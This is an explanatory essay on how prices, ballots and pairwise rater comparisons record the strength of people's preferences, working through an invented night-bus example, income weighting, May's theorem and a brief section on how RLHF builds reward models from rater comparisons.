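# How prices, votes and rater comparisons register the strength of preferences

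## What it means to measure how much people care

Preference intensity, or strength of preference, is how much a person cares about getting one option rather than another. Two neighbours may both want the park to stay open in the evening, but one sometimes walks there, while the other cares a good deal more because his children have nowhere else to play. This difference matters whenever someone has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, or one improvement against another.

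Methods of recording people's preferences differ in what they capture about strength. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get one option rather than another. On an ordinary ballot, each voter marks the option she prefers, and every mark counts the same. Under quadratic voting (QV), each person gets an artificial budget of "voice credits", usually the same for everyone, and spends v² credits to cast v votes on an issue. A rating scale offers a few ordered steps, such as "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor". In a binary comparison, a judge says only which of two items is better. In a graded comparison, she also says by how much, in a few ordered steps. AI developers rely heavily on comparisons when they train models on human judgments.

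### A night bus for five residents

We can test all these methods on one invented case, in which five residents have to decide whether their street gets a night bus. The table gives each resident's gain or loss in wellbeing if the bus runs.

| Resident | Gain from the night bus |
|---|---|
| Ana | +10 |
| Bo | −2 |
| Cy | −2 |
| Di | −2 |
| Ed | +1 |

By assumption, the unit means the same for all five residents. Their gains and losses sum to 10 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = +5, so the bus runs if the decision depends on the total. But three of the five are against it, so it would lose a majority vote.

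Researchers cannot observe these numbers, so they have to infer Ana's +10 from what she pays, how she votes or which box she ticks. How much they can infer depends on the kind of information in such behaviour.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information is only about the order of options, such as that Ana prefers the bus to no bus. Cardinal information is about the size of the differences between options, so it makes sense to say that one gap is twice another. A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred ones. In Broome's *Lessons from economics*, the function is cardinal if the ratios between its differences are meaningful but its zero and unit are arbitrary. Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, then changes nothing of substance. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a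 rise from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit.

Some economists doubt that people know how strong their own preferences are. Hal Varian asked in a textbook how you could tell that you like one bundle of goods twice as much as another. It might mean that you would run twice as far for it, wait twice as long, or gamble for it at twice the odds, but Varian found none of these readings especially compelling. Ng, in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, quotes the passage and answers it with three situations: your present one, your present one plus an ant bite, and a pool of sulphuric acid. A strict ordinalist can say that you prefer them in that order, but not that the gap between the first two is smaller than the gap between the last two. Ng finds it impossible to believe that these gaps can't be compared.

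The example is persuasive, but it doesn't establish full cardinality. It shows that people can rank the gaps between preferences without showing that they can put numbers on them. Gerasimou (2026), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, studies this intermediate case, in which people can say whether they prefer a to b more than they prefer c to d, but need not say how much more. He borrows an analogy from cognitive psychology, a pan balance, which tips toward the heavier item without showing its weight.

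### Why choices fix only the order

Economists have mostly preferred to infer preferences from what people do. Take a tenant who prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C, and two scales that might describe her:

| | Flat C | Flat B | Flat A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale u | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Scale u² | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Suppose a scale u gives options A, B and C the values 3, 2 and 0. The step from C to B is then twice as large as the step from B to A. On u², the step from C to B is 4 and the step from B to A is 5, so the first step is now the smaller one. Both scales predict the same choice from any set of options, because squaring keeps non-negative numbers in the same order, as does any other strictly increasing function f. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) applies this to money. If u(y) fits a person's choices at income y, then so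 does v(y) = f(u(y)). On v, the gain in wellbeing from one more unit of money is v′(y) = f′(u(y)) · u′(y), which depends on f, and the person's choices don't reveal f.

Gambles seem to show which scale is right. Suppose the tenant can have flat B for certain or a coin flip between A and C. The coin flip's expected value is 1.5 on u, below B's 2, but 4.5 on u², above B's 4. If she takes B, u seems to be the right scale. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, generalises this. If a person's choices among lotteries satisfy certain consistency axioms, there is a scale whose expected value she always maximises, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

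Hammitt replies that this scale need not measure wellbeing. The lottery with the highest expected u also has the highest f(expected u), for every increasing f. Suppose the tenant's wellbeing is u². The coin flip is then worth 1.5² = 2.25 to her and flat B is worth 4, so she still takes B. On this reading she took B because she dislikes risk, and her choice doesn't show which step between flats is larger. She would find each lottery exactly as good as some sure outcome, and ranking those outcomes requires knowing only which are better, not by how much. Hammitt extends the argument to rival theories of risky choice, and makes a similar argument against inferring strength of preference from how people spread their spending over time.

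Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. He argued that one could just as well square the scale and describe the person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. Arrow thought that giving the original scale ethical weight would let people's taste for gambling govern the distribution of income.

### The case for reading strength off gambles

Hammitt's argument is logically sound, but it leaves open which assumption to add to the choices. The best-known candidate is the Bernoulli axiom, which holds that people are neutral about risk to their wellbeing, so a sure amount of wellbeing is exactly as good as a gamble with the same expected amount. They may still dislike risk to money and prefer $100 to a coin flip that pays $200 or nothing. Under the axiom, only the zero point and unit of the wellbeing scale are arbitrary, so choices among lotteries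 do measure differences in wellbeing.

Broome concedes that the axiom looks implausible at first, since it implies that a certain hour of something good is no better than a coin flip between two hours and none. He argues for it from the idea that a larger amount of wellbeing is one that counts for more when we weigh it against another. Suppose x is better for a person than y, y is better than z, and getting y for certain is better for her than a coin flip between x and z. Then the risk of getting z instead of y outweighs the chance of getting x instead of y, so the gap between y and z must be larger than the gap between x and y. The lottery scale gives the same result, since u(y) > ½u(x) + ½u(z) rearranges to u(y) − u(z) > u(x) − u(y).

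Broome calls this argument weak on its own because, as in Hammitt's objection, the coin flip might be worse just because it is risky. But Broome thinks a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 strengthens the argument a good deal. The theorem assumes that what is good for each person and what is good overall both obey the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone. It follows that overall good is the sum of the individuals' lottery scales. The numbers that weigh one person's chances against each other therefore also weigh one person's gain against another's loss, which makes them harder to dismiss as a record of attitudes to risk.

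Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, defends the Bernoulli axiom but does not need it to measure wellbeing. He starts from a direct ranking of differences in wellbeing. If that ranking satisfies a set of plausible axioms, it yields a scale without using lotteries, and only the zero and unit of that scale are arbitrary. The Bernoulli axiom states that this scale and the lottery scale coincide. Adler considers that a reasonable default, and asks what could justify any particular degree of aversion to risk in wellbeing itself. If the axiom fails, he still has the ranking of differences. Broome has no such fallback, because for him the axiom is part of what a quantity of wellbeing means.

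Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, tentatively argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to any one cardinal scale. If she is right, Harsanyi was not confused when he adopted the lottery scale, and the quarrel with his critics is "a semantic storm in a teacup".

If the tenant can compare the step from C to B with the step from B to A without thinking about gambles, the Bernoulli axiom is a claim about her that may be false. Ng's ant bite example suggests that she can, at least roughly. Hammitt would accept that she can make this judgment but deny that any of her choices could confirm it, because the two steps start from different flats. Any figure for strength derived from choices therefore rests on an assumption that does not come from those choices.

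### Whose preferences, and about what

"How much people care" can refer to three different comparisons, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One comparison is between the strengths of a single person's preferences on different issues, such as whether Ana cares more about the night bus than about the library's opening hours. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, a paper on theories of wellbeing, uses this comparison to reject the view that a person's life goes better the more of her desires come true, because a strong desire for a good job should not count the same as a weak desire.

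Another comparison is between people on a single issue, such as whether the bus matters more to Ana than to Bo. Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv (2021), in *Who Cares More?*, study public housing, medical appointments and school places, where people largely agree on which flat, slot or school is better but differ in how much they value the improvement. Because people rank the options almost identically, their rankings give an official little help in deciding who should go first.

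Knowing each person's own scale perfectly would not settle this either. The unit of a cardinal scale is arbitrary, so an analyst could divide all of Ana's numbers by five and still describe her accurately. Her gain would become +2 and the total for the street would drop to −3. Preventing this requires a rule for matching units across people, and plausible rules give different answers. Gerasimou imagines one football fan who values three match tickets at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and another who values the same tickets at $100, $40 and $20. Getting the best ticket instead of the next best is worth $500 to the first fan and $60 to the second, so a planner who compares dollars favours the first fan, who may just be richer. Gerasimou's criterion compares where that step ranks among each fan's own steps. The first fan's $500 step is smaller than their next step down ($700), while the second fan's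 $60 step is larger than theirs ($20), so the second fan gets the best ticket.

Hammitt holds that there is no objective method for comparing strength of preference between people, or differences within one person, and that both must rest on judgment. Ng agrees that these comparisons are judgments but insists that they are judgments of fact. Ana gaining more than Bo loses does not by itself imply that the bus should run.

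The remaining comparison arises in AI training, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer has a language model write two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater says which is better. Developers use comparisons because raters are inconsistent when they assign marks, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The developer then trains a reward model, itself a language model, to turn these rankings into numerical scores, with the preferred answer scoring higher. To fit the scores, the developer uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the gap between two answers' scores to the probability that a rater chooses one over the other. Finally, the developer trains the original model to write answers that score well, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Christiano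 and colleagues introduced the approach in 2017 with Atari games and simulated robots, and Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to language models in 2022, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). Some later methods skip the separate reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

The developer needs to know how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100. Model B is slightly better on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons even though A is much better overall, because each improvement counts as one win. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only such ordinal data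 can pick the most preferred model in every case.

The preference in their set-up belongs to the developer alone, and they state that they are "not facing a social choice problem". Formally, their case resembles Ana's bus and library, with prompts in place of issues. In practice, hired raters make the judgments, so differences between people matter again. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's numbers by that rater's standard deviation, which is in effect a rule for comparing people.

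### Adding up the gains

Even if we knew every number in the night-bus table, the +5 would settle the matter only for someone who accepts adding them up. Utilitarians do, because they hold that the better outcome is the one with the larger total of wellbeing. Greaves points out that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the gains and losses but gave no justification for summing in particular. Arrow had a more basic complaint, which Gerasimou quotes at the start of his paper: "What are those objects we are adding up?"

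Prioritarians agree that the objects exist but weigh them differently. They add up g(u), where g rises more and more slowly, so a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Broome uses the square root as an example of such a g. If Ana starts at a wellbeing of 100 and the other four at 9, the bus lowers the sum of square roots by about 0.41, and a prioritarian using this formula rejects the bus. If Ana also starts at 9, the sum rises by about 0.46, and the prioritarian approves it. The gains and losses are the same in both cases, so a prioritarian also needs to know how well off people are, which the table does not show.

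Harsanyi thought his theorem justified simply adding up people's wellbeing. It does so only if the scales built from people's preferences over lotteries measure wellbeing, an assumption Hammitt does not accept. Broome finds the theorem convincing and concludes that, given the theorem, utilitarians and prioritarians disagree about how to measure wellbeing.

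## Willingness to pay: what a price records and how income enters it

Economists who want to put a number on strength of preference usually turn to money. When an option costs exactly her willingness to pay (WTP), a person doesn't mind whether she pays and gets it or keeps her money and goes without. Let u(bus, y) be Ana's wellbeing if the night bus runs and she has an income of y, and u(no bus, y) her wellbeing if it doesn't run. Her WTP is the amount m for which

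u(bus, y − m) = u(no bus, y).

If m is small compared with her income, every dollar she pays costs her about the same amount of wellbeing. That amount is her marginal utility of income, λ, so paying m dollars costs her λm. She is indifferent when this cost equals her gain from the bus, which means that

WTP ≈ gain in wellbeing ÷ λ.

Suppose a dollar adds more to Ana's wellbeing than to Bo's, Cy's or Ed's, perhaps because she is poor and they are comfortable.

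| Resident | Gain from the night bus | Wellbeing per dollar (λ) | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | 0.5 | +$20 |
| Bo | −2 | 0.1 | −$20 |
| Cy | −2 | 0.1 | −$20 |
| Di | −2 | 0.2 | −$10 |
| Ed | +1 | 0.1 | +$10 |
| Total | +5 | | −$20 |

A negative amount is what a resident would pay to keep the bus away. The opponents would pay $50 in total and the supporters $30, so a council that adds up the dollars rejects a bus that would raise total wellbeing. Ana and Bo would each pay $20 to get their way, although Ana's gain is five times Bo's loss. If the council multiplies each amount by that resident's wellbeing per dollar (the third column), it gets +5 again, but nobody can observe those values.

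A person's choices are the same whether her utility scale is u or any increasing function f(u), and so is her WTP. Replacing u with f(u) multiplies both her gain and her λ by f′(u), which cancels when the gain is divided by λ. Researchers can therefore infer WTP from behaviour but can't work back from it to the gain. Ana's $20 might come from a gain of 10 at 0.5 per dollar or a gain of 2 at 0.1 per dollar, and she would behave the same way in either case.

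The division is only a shortcut, and it is inaccurate when the payment is large. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, consider someone with a wealth of 50 and a 25 percent risk of death, who can pay to cut that risk to 18.75 percent. His utility is 10 + 5 ln(wealth) if he lives and ln(wealth) if he dies. The cut raises his expected utility by about 1.6 and an extra unit of money raises it by 0.08, so the shortcut gives a WTP of 20. The exact answer is 15.7, because paying makes him poorer and each further unit he gives up lowers his expected utility by more than the one before.

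Their example also shows that the value of money depends on more than income. At any given wealth, an extra unit of money is worth five times as much to this person alive as dead. Cutting his risk of death by one percentage point adds about 0.26 to his expected utility, whatever risk he starts from. By the shortcut, he would pay 3.2 for this if his starting risk is 25 percent, but 4.3 if it is 50 percent, because he is then more likely to die and have little use for the money. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect. A gravely ill patient may offer nearly everything she owns for a small chance of a cure, partly because she has little other use for the money.

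### What purchases and bids reveal

Suppose a private firm runs the night bus and charges $4. If Ana buys a ticket, we learn that the trip is worth at least $4 to her. If Bo stays at home, we learn that it is worth no more than $4 to him. Ana's purchase would look the same whether she was willing to pay $5 or $50. A firm that varies its fare can learn more. If 40 people ride at $4 and 30 ride at $6, ten riders value the trip at between $4 and $6. Economists use data like these to estimate demand curves, which show how willingness to pay is spread across a population but not how much Ana in particular would pay.

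Governments rely heavily on such evidence. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for weighing the costs and benefits of public projects, officials start from market prices and remove taxes and subsidies. They look for another method if a dominant seller has pushed the price up, if the product harms third parties, or if buyers don't realise how bad it is for them. For things that nobody sells, they can study related behaviour. Hedonic pricing, for example, compares house prices in areas with more and less green space. The travel cost method values a free park by counting the time and money people spend getting there. A council could estimate the value of a night bus by comparing rents on streets with and without one, but it would have to account for other differences between the streets.

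A second-price auction reveals the most a bidder would pay. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Ana values the last seat on a coach at $20. Her bid affects whether she wins, but if she wins, she pays the highest rival bid. If she bids $15 and the highest rival bid is $17, she misses a seat she could have had for $17. If she bids $25 and the highest rival bid is $22, she wins but pays $2 more than the seat is worth to her. Bidding something other than $20 makes no difference unless the highest rival bid falls between her bid and $20. Bidding $20 is therefore never worse than any other bid, and is sometimes better.

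The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which researchers use in experiments, needs only one bidder. Ana names an amount, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her amount. The random price replaces the rival bid, so she again does best by naming $20. But she has little reason to be precise. If every price between $0 and $40 is equally likely, naming $20 gives her an average gain of $5.00, and naming $15 or $25 gives her $4.69. A bored or confused participant whose answer is off by $5 therefore loses only 31 cents on average.

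Both procedures require a seller who can give the good to one person and withhold it from others. The council can't do that with a night bus, which runs past Bo's window whether or not he wants it. If the council charged each supporter the amount she named, Ana would be tempted to name less than $20 and hope that Ed made up the difference. If the council charged nothing, she could name $100 and turn the street's total from −$20 into +$60.

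### Asking people what they would pay

The council could also run a survey. Economists call the answers stated preferences, as opposed to preferences revealed by behaviour. HM Treasury warns officials that such answers are often biased or inconsistent, and allows them only where robust evidence from behaviour is lacking. Even so, the UK health department uses surveys to value the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines length of life with health.

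A respondent who will never have to pay loses nothing by naming a generous figure, and people often name more than they pay when the money is real. Economists call the excess hypothetical bias. Its effect on the decision depends on who exaggerates. If all five residents double their amounts, the total goes from −$20 to −$40 and the council still rejects the bus. If only Ana and Ed double theirs, the total becomes $60 − $50 = +$10 and the bus runs. Defenders of surveys reply that respondents have a reason to be honest if they believe their answers will affect both the decision and their own tax bill. Such surveys often ask for a yes or no to a stated price, as in a referendum. That makes the question more realistic, but a yes, like a purchase, shows only that WTP is at least the stated price.

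WTP should also respond to quantity. Some respondents give about the same amount for a small benefit as for a large one, which economists call insensitivity to scope. Critics suspect these people are expressing support for a good cause and have no particular value in mind. Defenders answer that value need not grow in proportion to quantity. For example, one bus at midnight may get Ana home from her shift, and four more may add little.

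This reply is convincing for buses but less so for small cuts in the risk of death. With the utility functions that Pratt and Zeckhauser use, a person with a 25 percent risk would pay 3.1 to cut it by one percentage point and 5.9 to cut it by two. Doubling the cut raises the amount he would pay by 92 percent. If respondents named the same amount for both cuts, their answers would poorly reflect preferences like his.

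A survey can ask Bo what he would pay to stop the bus or what payment he would accept to put up with it. The two amounts are equal under the shortcut formula, but they differ slightly in the exact equation because Bo is richer after accepting money than after paying it. If his utility of income is logarithmic and he would pay 1 percent of his income to avoid the bus, he would accept about 1.01 percent to put up with it. The gap is large only when the stakes are large. With the same utility function, someone who would pay half his income to avoid a loss would demand an amount equal to his whole income to accept it.

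In surveys and experiments, people often demand far more than this theory predicts, even for things of modest value. Some economists think this happens because respondents treat the question as a negotiation or because the goods have no close substitute. Others think people care more about losses than about equal gains. On that view, the gap reflects how strongly people feel, so removing it would discard information.

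The gap matters for public decisions because a benefit-cost test usually compares what the winners would pay with what the losers would accept. Suppose each resident demands twice as much to accept a loss as they would pay to avoid it. If the street has no bus, Ana and Ed would pay $30 to get one and the opponents would demand $100 to accept it, so the council doesn't add it. If the bus already runs and someone proposes to cancel it, the opponents would pay $50 to be rid of it and Ana and Ed would demand $60 to give it up, so the council keeps it. Whether the street has a bus therefore depends on whether it had one to begin with, even though the five residents' preferences are the same in both cases.

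### Weighting dollars by income

The council can't observe anyone's λ, but it may know people's incomes. Economists who want to correct WTP usually assume that each 1 percent rise in income lowers the value of an extra dollar by ε percent. The number ε is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income. If ε is 1, doubling someone's income halves what another dollar is worth to her, and if ε is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. Marginal utility is then proportional to 1/y^ε, and the weight on a person with income y, when the median income is y_m, is

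weight = (y_m ÷ y)^ε.

Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, explain that the formula uses a ratio of marginal utilities because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. A marginal utility of 4 means nothing by itself, but if it is 4 at one income and 2 at the median, a dollar is worth twice as much at the first income, whatever the unit. They interpret a weighted amount as what the person would pay for the same gain in wellbeing if she had the median income.

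UK officials use this formula with an ε of 1.3. A household on half the median income has a weight of about 2.46, so a gain of £1,000 counts as roughly £2,460. Officials first adjust incomes for household size and make-up, and HM Treasury requires them to show the weighted figures alongside the unweighted ones.

In the United States, official guidance included weighting for a shorter time. On his first day in office, President Biden asked for procedures to account for how the costs and benefits of regulations are distributed, and the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for regulatory analysis, covered weighting in its 2023 guidance. The government revoked that guidance in 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which, as Hammitt notes, does not endorse weighting. Under the 2003 guidance, agencies describe distributional effects separately.

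To apply the formula to the night bus, suppose that Bo, Cy and Ed each earn $60,000, Di earns $35,200 and Ana earns $17,400. With an ε of 1.3, these incomes give the same relative values of a dollar as the earlier table. The next table shows how the totals change if the council knows the incomes and dollar amounts but chooses a different ε. The totals are in dollars at the street's median income of $60,000.

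| ε | Weight on Ana | Weight on Di | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1.0 | 1.0 | −$20 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 | +$22 |
| 1.25 | 4.7 | 1.9 | +$44 |
| 1.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | +$50 |
| 1.61 | 7.3 | 2.4 | +$93 |
| 2.19 | 15.0 | 3.2 | +$239 |

The total turns positive at an ε of about 0.64, so the council approves the bus for any value from 1 upward. The exact value would matter more if the bus also cost $60 to run and people on the median income had to pay for it. The council would then reject the bus at 1.3 and approve it at 1.61.

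Officials disagree on ε even within one ministry. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets it at 1.0 for comparing costs and benefits in different years. It matters there because people in the future will probably be richer and value an extra pound less. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that the ministry commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 for both purposes and think the plausible range for the UK is 1 to 1.5.

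### Where the elasticity comes from

Acland and Greenberg pooled 1,727 estimates of ε from 158 studies and found a mean of 1.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.04. At the mean, a dollar to a household at the 10th percentile of the US income distribution counts 32 times as much as a dollar to one at the 90th. Critics find such weights implausible. Banzhaf, for example, pointed out that if ε is 2, someone with an income of $10,000 gets 100 times the weight of someone with $100,000. Acland and Greenberg reply that an extra $100 a month may buy the poorer person a third meal each day and the richer person one more nice evening out.

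That reply makes the weights look less strange, but it doesn't show that they are right. To judge that, we need to look at how researchers estimate ε. The technical annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* contain UK results for four methods.

Income tax schedules provide one estimate, on the assumption that lawmakers want every taxpayer to lose the same amount of wellbeing. If ε is 1, a flat percentage tax achieves this, and if ε is higher, the percentage has to rise with income. The assumption implies that

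ε = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ ln(1 − average tax rate).

For someone who pays 30 percent of her income in tax and 40 percent on her last pound, ε is ln 0.6 ÷ ln 0.7, or about 1.43. Groom and Maddison used the actual UK schedule and got 1.515. But lawmakers setting tax rates also have to raise revenue, avoid discouraging work and strike political bargains. Hammitt adds that they may favour poorer people because they give priority to the worse off. The estimate would then combine how much a pound is worth to the poor with how much priority lawmakers give them.

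Saving provides another estimate of ε. The more a household dislikes uneven consumption, the less it will postpone spending to earn interest. In the simplest model, consumption grows by (r − δ) ÷ ε each year, where r is the interest rate and δ is the household's impatience. If r exceeds δ by three percentage points and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, ε is 1.5. UK data on total consumption and interest rates give about 1.58. Hammitt objects that a household that maximises the sum of its utilities over time also maximises any increasing function of that sum. The curvature in the data may therefore show only that the household prefers steady consumption.

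The highest figure, 2.19, comes from the UK insurance market and is based on how much people pay to protect their wealth against loss. Hammitt's argument from the previous section applies to it, because aversion to risk does not necessarily show how quickly extra money loses its value. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* also classes the insurance figure as one of the less direct kinds of evidence, because what people buy depends on the cash they have, the terms of the contract and their mistakes.

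Life satisfaction comes closest to measuring wellbeing itself. Researchers compare how satisfied people say they are at different incomes. One UK estimate of ε is 1.32, with a confidence interval that includes 1. This method works only if the step from 3 to 4 on the scale is the same size as the step from 7 to 8, and if steps are the same size for everyone. Hammitt also points out that surveys don't always make clear whether people should rate their present life or their whole future.

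Finally, researchers can assume that some benefit, such as a small cut in the risk of death, adds the same wellbeing for everyone. If a rich man would pay $500 for it and a poor woman $100, a dollar is worth five times as much to her as to him. Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest a similar comparison using smoking, assuming that its pleasures and risks do not depend on wealth. But they argue that being alive is worth more to a wealthier person, because he can enjoy more. If they are right, the rich man's $500 partly reflects a larger gain, and the assumption of equal gains exaggerates the difference in what a dollar is worth.

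Groom and Maddison pooled the UK estimates of ε and got 1.53, and they could not reject the hypothesis that all the methods measure the same number. Acland and Greenberg see this kind of convergence as a basis for consensus. They regard estimating ε as a technical job for economists, because the value of an extra dollar follows from people's preferences, which people reveal through behaviour.

Hammitt denies that behaviour reveals how fast wellbeing rises with income. In his view every method rests on a strong assumption and evidence can't confirm or refute judgments about this relationship, so officials have to choose the weights by judgment. The agreement between methods only partly answers him. If insurance purchases measure dislike of risk and saving measures dislike of uneven consumption, similar numbers would show that people dislike both to a similar degree, but not how fast wellbeing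 rises with income. Someone who accepts the Bernoulli axiom, that people are neutral about risk to their wellbeing, can treat the insurance estimate as evidence about wellbeing.

Freeman and Groom's approach is closer to Hammitt's than their tables of estimates might suggest. In the annexes they call their ε of 1.25, which does not come from any one method, a "deliberate social calibration" and support it partly by asking what different values imply. Suppose a government takes a pound from someone and gives what remains after losses to someone with half as much to spend. With an ε of 1, the transfer is worthwhile as long as less than 50 percent is lost. With 1.25 the limit is 58 percent, and with 2 it is 75 percent. Readers can decide which limit seems right without any theory of insurance or saving. Hammitt likewise recommends considering directly how much an extra dollar matters at different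 incomes.

### What income leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of ε would correct only for income. Acland and Greenberg imagine two people with the same income and tastes who would pay the same for a fly-fishing trip, but one is easier to please and enjoys it more. They assume that people who are easier to please are equally common in rich and poor groups, so the differences average out. That assumption is reasonable for a national policy that affects millions of people, but less helpful for a street of five, where the result depends on whether Ana in particular gets as much out of a dollar as other people on $17,400.

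Hammitt shows that two simple, seemingly harmless ways of matching people whose utility functions differ can lead to opposite conclusions about who is better off. Suppose one person is more averse to risk than another. If an analyst assumes that the two are equally well off at one low income and at one high income, the more risk-averse person comes out better off at every income in between. If the analyst instead assumes that, at the poverty line, the two are equally well off and would gain equally from an extra dollar, the more risk-averse person comes out worse off at every other income.

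Hammitt also expects weights to be smaller for older people than for younger people with the same income, because older people have fewer years to pay for, are less likely to be supporting children, and may be too ill to enjoy some of what money can buy. Medical bills have the opposite effect, since they make money more valuable. He warns that analysts cannot simply attach weights to whatever traits seem deserving, citing Sher's proof that such weights can lead to circular rankings, in which policy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Weights avoid this if they all derive from one consistent formula for social welfare.

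A decision-maker may also care more about gains to the poor than the extra wellbeing alone would justify, as prioritarians do. Acland and Greenberg want to keep this concern out of the weights. Suppose one policy raises the wellbeing of the rich by 100 units and lowers that of the poor by 25, while another lowers the wellbeing of the rich by 100 and raises that of the poor by 75. If gains and losses to the poor count double, both policies score +50, although the first raises total wellbeing and the second lowers it. A minister who saw only the scores could not tell the policies apart. Acland and Greenberg would rather report total wellbeing, together with the weight on the poor at which a policy's weighted total changes sign. The minister then only has to decide whether her own weight is above or below that point.

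### The case for adding up plain dollars

Some economists would leave WTP unweighted. On the night-bus street, the opponents would pay $50 to avoid the bus and the supporters only $30 to get it, so the opponents could pay the supporters to do without it. Bo and Cy could put in $12 each and Di $6, and they could give $20 to Ana and $10 to Ed. Ana would gain 10 units of wellbeing and Ed 1, as much as the bus would give them. Bo, Cy and Di would lose 1.2 units each instead of 2. Total wellbeing would rise by 7.4 units, compared with 5 for the bus, and nobody would be worse off than with the bus.

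Economists call such a change a potential Pareto improvement, meaning that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The test doesn't require comparing wellbeing between people. Acland and Greenberg accept that anyone who uses benefit-cost analysis for this test must not apply weights, because weighted amounts no longer show whether there is enough money for the compensation. They think analysts should measure wellbeing instead.

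On this argument, projects should go ahead if they pass the unweighted test, and the government should help poorer people through taxes and cash payments. Cash lets Ana decide whether to spend $20 on transport. Weights also discourage people from earning more, which is the main drawback of taxes. If the council favours low earners in every project, a resident who gets a raise loses influence over all of them.

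All of this depends on the money actually being paid. Pratt and Zeckhauser consider a town where poor people swim and rich people play tennis. Adding up WTP may favour tennis courts even though a pool would add more wellbeing, and the payments that could correct this often aren't made because they cost too much to arrange. If nobody pays Ana, the street can choose only between the bus, at +5, and no bus, at 0. Acland and Greenberg describe a policy that is worth $100 to a corporate lawyer and costs a cleaner $90. It passes the unweighted test by $10, but they expect many people to find it repugnant to call that a gain in welfare.

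Acland and Greenberg argue that unweighted sums favour the rich every time. They are answering defenders who say that the effects even out because some projects help the rich and others help the poor. Suppose a dollar adds 0.1 units of wellbeing for a rich person and 0.5 for a poor one, and a policy adds 10 units for one of them and takes 8 from the other. If the rich person gains, the policy shows a benefit of $100 and a cost of $16. If the poor person gains, the benefit is $20 and the cost is $80. Total wellbeing rises by 2 units in both cases, but the policy passes the test only if the rich person gains.

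Pratt and Zeckhauser ask which rule people would choose before they knew how rich they would be or what dangers they would face. They conclude that, for public spending that reduces the risk of death, people would multiply each person's WTP by what money turns out to be worth to that person. This corrects for both the dead-anyway effect and differences in wealth. People would still agree to spend somewhat more on protecting a wealthy life than a poor one, because wealth makes life more enjoyable.

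## One person, one vote: what a ballot leaves out, and the case for leaving it out

On an ordinary ballot, Ana gets one vote, the same as Bo and Ed. Her low income no longer counts against her, but her +10 gives her vote no extra weight. The night bus loses three votes to two, and the street misses out on a total gain of 5.

### May's theorem

The best-known formal argument for majority rule comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, only majority rule meets four conditions. Each voter submits +1 (for the bus, say), −1 (against it) or 0 (no preference), and the rule turns these ballots into a win for the bus, a defeat or a tie. The conditions are:

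- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of ballots.
- If voters swap ballots with each other, the result stays the same.
- If every voter reverses her ballot, the result reverses too.
- If the bus is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, the bus wins.

Swapping ballots between residents doesn't change the result, so only the number of ballots of each kind matters. Suppose two residents are for the bus, two are against, and the rule makes the bus win. If all of them reverse their ballots, the bus has to lose. But there are still two ballots on each side, so the bus also has to win. Equal numbers must therefore produce a tie. If one more resident then comes out for the bus, the fourth condition makes it win, and further supporters keep it ahead. By the same reasoning, the bus loses when its opponents outnumber its supporters.

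For each condition, Hansen's (2009) slides give a rule that breaks it but meets the other three. Counting Ana's ballot twice violates the condition about voters swapping ballots, and would turn the street's vote into a 3–3 tie. A two-thirds requirement treats the options unequally, so reversing every ballot may not reverse the result. Requiring unanimity fails the fourth condition, because one extra supporter may make no difference.

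None of the four conditions concerns strength of preference, which May had already excluded by limiting ballots to +1, 0 and −1. Ana at +10 and Ed at +1 have to submit the same ballot. Suppose instead that residents can submit any number, and that the bus runs if the numbers add up to more than zero. This rule gives one result for every set of ballots, ignores who submitted which number, reverses when everyone reverses, and responds whenever anyone's number goes up. It meets all four conditions, and if the residents report their true gains and losses, the bus runs. Someone can therefore accept May's conditions and still reject majority rule. The theorem supports majority rule only if there is already a good reason to keep strength of preference off the ballot.

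### When the majority also has the larger total

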